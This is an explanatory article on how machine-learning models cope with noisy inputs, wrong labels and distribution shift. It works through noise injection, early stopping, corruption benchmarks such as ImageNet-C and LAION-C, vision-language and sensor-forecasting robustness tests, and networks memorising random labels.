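# Robustness of machine-learning models to noisy real-world data: tolerance, adaptation, recovery and overfitting

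## Noise, overfitting and the ways to withstand noise

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep its accuracy when the data it receives in use differ from the data it learned from. Such differences are common because lenses get dirty, sensors drop readings, people write down wrong answers, and hospitals buy new scanners. Statisticians and engineers have studied the problem since long before today's AI systems, and some of the most useful results come from work on small neural networks in the 1990s.

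A model, for these purposes, is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns an input x (the pixels of a photograph) into a prediction f(x) ("cat"). Training starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer, or label, yᵢ, and from a loss function ℓ that scores how bad a prediction is. The training program adjusts the weights to make the average loss small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

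Training usually minimizes the average loss over the examples by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss slopes for each weight, moves every weight a small step downhill, and repeats. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that the empirical risk stands in for the expected loss over the whole population of data, which nobody can compute. The substitution fails if the examples represent that population badly, or if the population changes after training.

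### What can be wrong with the data

Input noise is error in the data a model receives, such as the grain in a photograph taken in a dim restaurant. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) traces the common kinds to physical causes: low light causes fine random grain, bit errors cause isolated wrong pixels, fast camera movement causes blur, and ice crystals on a lens cause frost patterns. A corruption is a defined degradation of this sort, usually graded by severity.

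Label noise means that some training examples have wrong labels, as when someone sorting family photographs files one twin under the other's name. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, list its sources: too little information to decide, mistakes by experts, legitimate disagreement between experts, and data-entry errors, which by the estimates they cite affect around five percent of entries in real databases. The errors may occur at random, affect some classes more than others, or cluster among borderline cases. Most experiments flip labels artificially, and Frénay and Kabán reported that nobody yet knew which pattern was the most realistic. Wrong labels in the test data also distort the accuracy that developers measure. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) reports that noise in the inputs usually does less harm than noise in the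 labels. This is at best a rule of thumb, since images taken through a lens covered in mud carry no information, however good their labels are.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In covariate shift, only the inputs change, and the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs receives cartoons. In label shift, the class frequencies change. During an influenza epidemic, for example, the disease causes the same symptoms as before, but far more of the people in a waiting room have it. In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system that is right in one city can be wrong in another.

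No method can handle arbitrary shifts in the data. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case in which the words "cat" and "dog" swap meanings. The pictures would look the same as before, so no number of unlabelled pictures could reveal the change.

Milder shifts can be corrected, within known limits. If only the inputs change, developers can weight each training example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. Suppose that cartoons make up 10 percent of the training pictures and 50 percent of the pictures in use, and that the rest are photographs. Each cartoon then gets a weight of 5 and each photograph a weight of about 0.56. If the training data had no cartoons, the ratio would be infinite and the correction would fail. The textbook gives a first-hand account of a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had blood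 from patients and had recruited university students as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and alcohol consumption, none of which had anything to do with the disease. According to the textbook, conventional corrections were unlikely to help.

The categories overlap. One foggy photograph is input noise, but a foggy winter, for a model that learned in summer, is distribution shift.

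### Overfitting and early stopping

*Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) explains overfitting with the example of fitting a polynomial to points that lie near a smooth curve, each shifted slightly up or down by chance. A polynomial with too few coefficients misses the shape of the curve, while one with too many also fits the chance errors and predicts new points badly, even as its error on the original points approaches zero. Overfitting means fitting peculiarities or noise in the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data.

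Noise in the answers is not enough to cause it. In a companion paper from the same year, Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, notes that with squared error and unlimited data the best function is the average answer for each input, so that errors which cancel out do no lasting harm. Overfitting needs a finite data set and a model flexible enough to reproduce individual examples. (Errors that lean one way do not cancel, and more data of the same kind will not remove them.)

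Early stopping is the simplest defence. Developers set some data aside and measure the error on it during training. That error typically falls and then rises while the training error keeps falling, and developers keep the weights from the point where it was lowest. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical support for doing this when some labels are wrong. It proves, for a two-layer network on idealised data, that training first fits the correctly labelled examples and only later memorises the wrong ones. Early stopping depends on the held-out data, though. If they come from the same sunny summer as the training data, the lowest error on them is a poor guide to how well the model will work in winter.

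### Average case and worst case

"Robust" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Average-case robustness is the expected accuracy over common corruptions. For corruptions c drawn at roughly their real-world frequency, Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

E[ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ], with the expectation taken over c.

Worst-case robustness is the accuracy that survives the most harmful small change to each input. If δ is the change and b a limit on its size, it is

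P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ b ).

Here, an example counts as correct only if no permitted change can make the model get it wrong. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) states the matching training objective, which is the average loss when each example undergoes its own most damaging change δ. Adversarial training searches for these changes and minimises that average.

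Accuracy under random changes and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. A classifier that gets every test image wrong under one in a hundred of the permitted changes, and right under the rest, has 99 percent accuracy when the changes are random but a worst-case accuracy of zero. Robey and colleagues propose a measure in between, which counts an image as a failure only when more than a chosen share of the changes cause an error. With that share set at 5 percent, this classifier scores 100 percent. Which measure to use depends on where the noise comes from. An attacker searches for changes that cause errors, so worst-case accuracy matters more for attacks than for natural noise such as fog.

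### The price of tolerance

One way to prepare a model for noisy inputs is to put noise into its training inputs. What that does, and what it costs, is already visible in a linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum w·x of its inputs. Add to each input independent random noise ξ with mean zero and variance s², and expand the squared error:

E[(w·(x + ξ) − y)²] = E[(w·x − y)²] + 2E[(w·x − y)(w·ξ)] + E[(w·ξ)²]

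The middle term is zero, because the noise averages to zero whatever x and y happen to be. In the last term the products of noise on different inputs also average to zero, and only the squares remain. So

noisy error = clean error + s²‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Minimising an error plus a multiple of the squared weights is a standard statistical method called ridge regression, known among neural-network researchers as weight decay. Noise in the inputs makes large weights expensive, since a large weight amplifies the noise along with the signal.

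Now take a single input with mean zero and variance 1, and let the true answer equal the input, so that the true weight is 1. The clean error of a weight w is (w − 1)². If the inputs carry noise of variance 0.25, the noisy error is (w − 1)² + 0.25w². Setting the slope to zero gives 2(w − 1) + 0.5w = 0, hence w = 0.8. At the true weight the noisy error is 0.25. At 0.8 it is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. But the clean error, which was zero, is now 0.04. The same sum for stronger noise gives:

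| Noise variance | Best weight for noisy inputs | Noisy error at weight 1 | Noisy error at best weight | Clean error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often inputs are noisy. With noise variance 0.25, a weight of 0.8 reduces the error by 0.05 on noisy inputs and increases it by 0.04 on clean ones, so it helps overall only if more than four in nine inputs are noisy. For example, tuning a model for fog that occurs twice a year makes it slightly worse on all the other days.

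The penalty also shrinks some weights more than others. With uncorrelated inputs and noise of variance s², the weight on an input of variance v shrinks to v/(v + s²) of its true value. At s² = 0.25, an input of variance 4 keeps 94 percent of its weight, while one of variance 0.05 keeps 17 percent. Training with noise therefore makes a model favor high-variance inputs over low-variance ones, even when the low-variance inputs are informative.

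For neural networks the result holds only approximately. Bishop expanded the network's output for small noise and found that training with noise amounts to adding a penalty, proportional to the noise variance, on the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. This penalises outputs that change sharply when the input changes slightly. A second term, involving curvature, vanishes near the minimum. The derivation assumes a large data set and small noise that averages to zero. Impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with black or white, does not average to zero because it pulls every pixel towards mid-grey on average.

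Early stopping has a similar effect, as Bishop showed for quadratic error functions. In the one-weight example, if training starts at w = 0 and each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the true weight, the weight reaches 0.79 after 15 steps, close to the value the noise penalty would give.

Robustness does not always reduce clean accuracy. The one-weight model had learned the exact truth, so the penalty had no overfitting to reduce. Real networks do overfit, and a little noise can improve both their clean accuracy and their robustness. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) trained an image network on small photographs in 100 classes and added random noise only on about every fifth pass through the data. Error on clean images fell from 25.7 to 24.9 percent, and mean error on corrupted images fell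 from 52.6 to 47.5 percent. The clean gain of 0.8 points is not large relative to the standard errors of about 0.3 points, but the corrupted gain of 5.1 points is. In those runs, the noisy training steps were 0.4 times the size of the clean ones. When the researchers raised that factor to 2, corrupted error fell further, to 43.5 percent, but clean error rose to 26.9 percent, higher than without noise. The trade-off therefore returned when the noisy steps were large enough. They attribute the clean gain to noise moving the training away from narrow, overfitted solutions, which is plausible, though accuracy figures alone cannot establish it.

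### Tolerate, adapt or fall back

Training for tolerance fixes one compromise between clean and noisy data in advance. The alternative is to change the model when noise appears. In the one-weight example, if half the inputs are noisy, the best single weight is 0.89, with an average error of 0.111. A system that used weight 1 in clean periods and 0.8 in noisy ones would reduce the error to 0.10. It could find the second weight without labels, because noise of variance 0.25 raises the variance of the incoming data from 1 to 1.25, and 1/1.25 is 0.8. Test-time adaptation, which changes a deployed model using the unlabelled data it receives, relies on this kind of information.

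Such clues can also mislead. Suppose the variance rises to 1.25 because the true signal has become more variable, with no noise. The right weight is still 1, so a system that moves to 0.8 raises its error from 0 to 0.05. If instead the true weight flips from 1 to −1, the variance stays at 1 and the system does not adapt, although nearly every prediction now has the wrong sign. An adapting model minimises a proxy loss, a quantity it can compute without labels, and it improves only to the extent that lowering the proxy also lowers the true error.

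The remaining response is to detect unreliable input and stop relying on the model. A system with a fallback warns, slows down, stops or hands over to a person when its checks flag the input as unreliable. The model no longer has to be right in fog, but the system needs a dependable detector and a safe action to take. A walking robot can stand still, while a car at speed in low sun has fewer options.

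Adaptation and fallback both take time, and average accuracy doesn't show how a model performs in the meantime. In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual theory of learning from data streams adds up performance over the whole stream, whereas a deployed model has to recover soon after each shift and then stay reliable. A driver-assistance camera that is right 99 percent of the time over ten hours may be wrong for six consecutive minutes, during which people could get hurt.

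## Photograph classifiers tested on corrupted images

For years the standard test of tolerance to input noise was ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, by degrading its 50,000 validation photographs in 15 ways. Three are kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and the other four are contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 degraded copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million test images. Where possible, they also varied each corruption between photographs, so that every fog cloud is different.

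The test is meant to show how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the test's 15 corruptions, and to say so if they do. They may train on other distortions.

### Two ways to score the same network

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so a plain average would mix easy and hard tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the share of photographs that a network f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

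CE(c) = Σₛ E_f(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where the sums run over the five severities. The average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A second score first subtracts the errors that each network makes on clean photographs:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E_f(s, c) − E_f(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

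This measures how much accuracy a classifier loses when the images are corrupted. The table gives the first score for AlexNet and three later networks, with separate values for four of the corruptions.

| Network | Clean error (%) | Mean corruption error | Brightness | Fog | Glass blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 68 | 75 | 98 | 94 |
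| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 69 | 78 | 91 | 85 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 57 | 66 | 89 | 77 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent, and mean corruption error, measured as a percentage of AlexNet's, fell from 100 to 76.7. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had hardly changed, and if anything had declined. For example, suppose AlexNet gets 80 percent of the corrupted photographs wrong. ResNet-50 then gets about 76.7 percent as many wrong, or 61.4 percent of the photographs. Corruption has raised AlexNet's error by 80 − 43.5 = 36.5 points and ResNet-50's by 61.4 − 23.9 = 37.5 points, so the relative corruption error is 37.5/36.5, or 103 percent. Corruption adds about the same number of points to both models' error, and ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors on corrupted photographs because it makes far fewer errors on all photographs.

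It is also reasonable to compare the share of its accuracy that each network keeps, instead of subtracting. With the same assumed figures, AlexNet's accuracy drops from 56.5 to 20 percent, so it keeps 35 percent of its accuracy, while ResNet-50's drops from 76.1 to 38.6 percent, so it keeps 51 percent. By that measure ResNet-50 is clearly more robust. For someone choosing a network for a dirty camera, the plain error on corrupted photographs matters most, and ResNet-50's is lower. The relative score is useful for finding out whether researchers have made progress on noise in particular or only on classification in general.

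The two kinds of progress can come apart. ResNet-18 makes more errors than VGG-19 on clean photographs and fewer on corrupted ones.

### Networks that overfit to one kind of noise

One obvious remedy is to train on degraded photographs. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested how far this helps and compared the networks with people. The human observers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The laboratory collected 82,880 answers across twelve kinds of distortion. Three well-known networks with ordinary training did about as well as the observers when only the colours changed, and worse on every other distortion. Under strong noise, one of the networks labelled nearly every picture "bottle".

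The researchers then trained new networks from scratch, each on one distortion. Each network far outperformed the human observers on the distortion it was trained on, but the training helped only a little on some other distortions and worsened performance on others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed bounds. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on one was close to guessing on the other.

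Training on more varied conditions did not make networks robust to a type of noise left out of training. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight conditions each, leaving out one of two types of noise. These networks scored between 11 and 14 percent on the missing noise. Guessing gives about 6 percent, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70 percent.

A network would fail in this way if it learned a rule that exploits the peculiarities of one kind of noise. Under salt-and-pepper noise, many pixels are still exactly right, so a good rule would be to ignore pure black and pure white pixels and fill the gaps from their neighbours. Under uniform noise, almost no pixel is exactly right and few are pure black or white, so that rule would remove little, and averaging neighbouring pixels would work better. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it cannot show which rules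 the networks had learned.

The network has overfitted to a type of noise rather than memorised individual pictures, since it does well on new pictures with the same noise. Early stopping, the usual safeguard, therefore does not work here. The error on held-out photographs with salt-and-pepper noise stays low throughout, so monitoring it cannot reveal poor performance on uniform noise.

### Training with mild noise and with mixtures

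Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about training with noise. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise than they did. They start with a ResNet-50 already trained on clean photographs. In each training batch, they leave half of the photographs clean to protect clean accuracy. To every pixel of the other half, they add an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, then clip the results to the valid range. They then update the weights as usual. In a linear model, this would amount to ridge regression. They tried several values of σ and found that the choice matters a great deal, with one fixed value working best.

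With a well-chosen σ, this simple method beat almost all earlier defences on ImageNet-C for that network. The results improved further when the researchers replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second, small network, which learns to produce the pixel noise that causes the classifier the most errors. The classifier trains on a mixture of clean photographs and photographs with noise from the current and earlier rounds, so that it remains robust to the earlier noise.

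Part of the gain is unsurprising, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions and shot and impulse noise are similar to it. But Rusak and colleagues report equivalent results on the corruptions that are not noise, which suggests that this is not just overfitting to noise again. The networks of 2018 gave no reason to expect that result. The experiment by Wiemann and colleagues showed that mild noise need not reduce accuracy on clean images.

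AugMix avoids the test corruptions altogether. Its inventors, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, removed every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes of brightness and contrast, and used no noise or blur. What remains are operations such as rotating, shifting and reducing the number of colour levels. For each training photograph the program works as follows:

1. It makes three altered copies, each by applying one to three randomly chosen operations in a row.
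2. It averages the three copies pixel by pixel, with random weights.
3. It blends the result with the original photograph, again with a random weight, so that the picture does not drift too far from the original.
4. It repeats the whole procedure to get a second mixture.
5. It trains the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar answers for all three pictures.

The last step uses an extra term in the loss. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes for the original and the two mixtures, and let M be their average. The term is

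JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 90 percent for the original and the first mixture but 30 percent for the second. The average is 70 percent, and the term is about 0.19. If all three answers agreed, it would be zero. The penalty therefore falls on networks that change their minds when the picture changes in ways that should not matter.

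Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with the same 15 corruptions. Averaged over four network designs, error on corrupted photographs fell from 29.0 to 12.5 percent with 10 classes and from 55.6 to 38.3 percent with 100 classes. Accuracy on clean photographs did not fall with 10 classes. Some other popular alterations did not improve robustness. In the 10-class test, blanking out a random square of each training photograph raised error on corrupted photographs slightly, to 30.2 percent. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for worst-case noise, lowered it only to 27.2 percent.

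Augmentations do well on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions, according to *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021), as reported in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025). For example, AugMix may average a photograph with a copy shifted a few pixels to the left, which smears the edges much as a moving camera does. A gain on ImageNet-C therefore shows that a method helps against these corruptions and others like them, not that it helps against unseen corruptions in general. A classifier that is likely to face a different corruption, such as mud on the lens, should be tested on it.

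### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C measures tolerance of unfamiliar corruptions only if the model was trained on clean photographs, as most of ImageNet's are. Newer models, however, learn from billions of pictures collected from the web, where blurry, grainy and heavily compressed snapshots are common. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of this kind, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found matching pictures for all four groups. A model trained on thousands of foggy photographs may therefore do well on artificial fog without being able to handle corruptions that are new to it.

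They therefore designed a replacement, LAION-C, with six distortions that hardly occur anywhere:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a photograph with another small picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random blocks sideways and displaces the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the photograph as short line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
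- Stickers pastes up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs onto it.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

LAION-C has 131,040 images in 16 broad classes, with corruptions at five severities, as in ImageNet-C. To check that the images are unusual, Li and colleagues compared their features with those of LAION pictures, using a standard measure of distance between image collections. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

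They tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept pictures. For comparison, nineteen people, mostly students, completed a total of 11,400 trials. They had two and a half seconds to look at each picture and two more to choose a class. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over severities. "Best human" is the accuracy of the best participant on each distortion.

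| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checker-board | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| ViT-H | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 88.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
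| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| Best human | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average human | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

The best models match or beat the best people, which reverses the 2018 result, but a different choice of distortions would have changed the overall winner. On the first three distortions, which break up outlines and textures, EVA02-L averages 63 percent and the best people average 64. Nearly all of the models' advantage comes from the other three, which hide parts of the photograph or change its lighting.

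The figures for shapes and stickers also need some caution. Li and colleagues report ViT-H's accuracy on them as 64.4 and 24.6 percent in one place, but as averages of about 12 and 45 percent in another. The results for the other four distortions do not have this problem.

### Better generalisation or prior exposure

High scores on ImageNet-C can mean that models have become better at handling unfamiliar images or that they saw similar images in training. Researchers can't tell which from ImageNet-C scores alone unless they know what was in the training data. Results on LAION-C provide several clues about which explanation is right.

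Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on 336,000 photographs with the six LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy on distorted photographs rose from 57 to 88 percent, while its accuracy on clean ones fell only from 99.8 to 99.2 percent. The best models in the table reached about 67 percent on the distorted photographs, far below 88 percent, so they are unlikely to have been trained on anything very similar, and their score requires some real generalisation.

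The amount of web data doesn't explain the ranking either. Two medium-sized models have almost the same accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, 85.4 and 85.5 percent. The one trained on two billion web pictures scored 36.4 percent on LAION-C, and the one trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k collection scored 47.1 percent. The models also differ in how finely they divide a picture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Across 40 strong models, scores on ImageNet-C and LAION-C have a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.66, which means that about five out of six pairs of models come in the same order on both tests. If ImageNet-C scores reflected only exposure to blur and compression, they should predict performance on LAION-C's mosaics and stickers less well than this.

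Training may also prepare a model for a distortion it has not seen. The two EVA models learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help them recognize partly covered objects. Stickers at the highest severity cover about 92 percent of the object. Some models still name it correctly, apparently by using the background, such as the sea around a boat. The test photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, and the vision models in the table had all trained on ImageNet, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn which backgrounds go with which objects. Relying on the background could mislead them when an object appears in a less familiar setting.

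The pattern of errors supports the view that models and people work differently. Li and colleagues measured it with the statistic

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is how often that would happen by chance. If each is right on 60 percent of pictures, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 would give a κ of 0.25. The measured values ran up to about 0.45, where 1 would mean errors on exactly the same pictures.

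On balance, the evidence suggests that prior exposure has made ImageNet-C much easier than it was in 2019, and that the best models also generalise better than networks did then.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

By 2026 many tests concerned vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models with openly available weights on 49 kinds of alteration, most at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. The nine models in the main comparison correctly answered between 85 and 91 percent of a set of everyday visual questions on clean pictures. Most alterations did little harm, but each of the nine lost between 26 and 34 percentage points on its worst setting. Strong upsampling and elastic stretching caused the biggest losses.

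How bad a picture looks to a person was a poor predictor of how far scores fell. A strong reduction in brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a barely visible frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1 and turning pictures upside down by 10.3. Glass blur was also the corruption on which ResNet-50 had improved least over AlexNet, so this weakness has lasted through several generations of models. Saxena and colleagues suspect that it is related to how current models cut a picture into patches, since these distortions disturb the arrangement inside each patch. How often models saw similar pictures in training explains only part of the pattern. Upside-down photographs are presumably rare on the web, but enlarged small pictures are not.

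A vision-language model can also look robust because it hardly uses the picture. On a second set of harder, exam-style questions, one small model scored 31.5 percent with clean pictures and about 24 percent with none, so corruption could lower its score by only about seven points. Averaged over the 133 settings, the model scored half a point higher with corrupted pictures than with clean ones, a difference well within chance for 532 questions.

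In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models and found that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the probabilities behind the answers less trustworthy. Some wrong answers become right by luck, and some right answers stay right with much less support. The researchers chose questions on which corruption changes the predictions, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

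Fewer results are available for the largest commercial models. *BRUCE* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.7 on corrupted science questions and reports that it got none right on one multiple-choice chemistry set, even with clean pictures. *BRUCE* attributes this to the difficulty of the questions, but guessing would normally score above zero. A problem with the answer format or the scoring is at least as likely, so the result should not count as evidence about robustness.

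### The same test for sensor readings

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the design of ImageNet-C to sensor readings instead of pictures. The models it tests predict air pollution, the output of a wind turbine, the state of an electricity transformer and motorway traffic from the last 96 hours of readings. The benchmark adds eight faults to these readings, one at a time and at random severity, but leaves the value to predict unchanged. A sensor may drift, lose amplitude, become noisy, show a spike, get stuck or drop out, or its time axis may stretch or shrink. The main score is the average squared error under the worst of the eight faults, divided by the error on clean readings.

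This score can also mislead on its own. On the traffic data, a trivial forecaster that repeats the previous day's readings had an error only 1.21 times as high under its worst fault as on clean data. But its clean error was 1.270, almost three times that of PatchTST, the model with the lowest clean error. PatchTST had the second-highest degradation, and another model with a higher clean error did better once sensors failed. Windmann and colleagues therefore report clean error, error under faults and the ratio together. Chronos-2, a large general-purpose forecasting model that they used without further training, degraded the most on the transformer and traffic data. On the air and turbine data, it was no better than a forecaster that repeats the last value.

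Remedies again worked mainly against particular faults. Windmann and colleagues trained some models on seven other faults, similar but not identical to the eight in the test. This consistently reduced the degradation on the traffic data, where missing and stuck readings do the most damage. On the air and turbine data it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on the random starting point of training. Adversarial training helped on the air and turbine data, where noise is the main problem, but increased the degradation on the traffic data. The test simulates all the faults and applies them one at a time, and the severities do not reflect how often real sensors fail. Windmann and colleagues recommend using the test to screen out fragile models, then checking the rest against a plant's own recorded faults before relying on their forecasts.

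## Networks trained on wrong labels

Neural networks can fit labels that contain no information. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by replacing every training label in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in 10 classes) with a random one. They kept the training settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting.

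| Network | Photographs | Training labels | Accuracy on training labels | Accuracy on test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | True | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | Random | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | True | 99.5 | 59.8 |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | Random | 95.2 | 0.1 |

The networks reproduced all or nearly all of the random labels they were trained on, and training took only moderately longer than with the true labels. They did no better than chance on new photographs, because the random labels were unrelated to the images. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

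The networks have more than enough weights to fit wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights, while the small Inception network had 1.6 million.

The classical explanation of why models work on new data is that they are too simple to fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that such a model would have shown a high training error on random labels. These networks did not, so simplicity in this sense cannot explain the 85.8 percent. The usual safeguards cannot explain it either, because the ImageNet network still fitted 91 percent of the random labels with two safeguards switched on.

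### Patterns first, exceptions later

Networks trained on true labels learn some examples sooner than others. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained 100 networks for a single pass through the data, each from a different random start. With true labels, nearly all the networks classified many of the same examples correctly and got certain others wrong. With random data, the differences between examples were much smaller. If the networks had memorised each example separately, all the examples would have been about equally hard to learn, so the easy ones suggest that the networks were using patterns that many examples share.

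Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, attributes this to the way gradients add up. Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of cats, 80 labelled "cat" and 20 labelled "dog". Early in training, each picture changes the weights on features that cats have in common, such as pointed ears. Eighty pictures push those weights towards "cat" and 20 push them towards "dog", for a net push of 60 towards "cat". To fit the 20 exceptions, the network must later use details that set each picture apart, such as a curtain in the background. This explanation only works if the errors have no pattern. If the 20 mislabelled cats are all Siamese, the network can learn early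 in training to label Siamese cats "dog".

Memorising also makes predictions more fragile. Arpit and colleagues measured the share of held-out images whose predicted class changed when they altered the pixels by an amount too small to see. This share rose sharply as the network moved from fitting the patterns to fitting the random labels. Of the safeguards they tried, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was the most effective at slowing memorisation without reducing accuracy on real data.

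### Wrong labels in real datasets

Even standard test sets contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten of them in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used a trained model's predictions to flag suspicious labels, then had five paid online workers review each flagged example, or a sample of the flagged examples in the two largest sets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3 percent, with a range from 0.15 percent for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1 percent for QuickDraw (sketches). The rate for ImageNet was 5.8 percent.

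These are lower bounds, because the program misses some errors. Experts who spent over a minute on each picture judged that 16 percent of the unflagged ImageNet pictures they reviewed also had label errors, which would bring the total to about 20 percent. But in more than half of these cases, the picture showed the labelled object together with another one, so the label was incomplete rather than wrong.

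The errors also have patterns. For example, people mistake a tiger for a cheetah far more often than for a CD player. Large networks seem to reproduce such patterns more than small ones. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on 1,428 ImageNet pictures for which the workers agreed on a better label. The large NASNet ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

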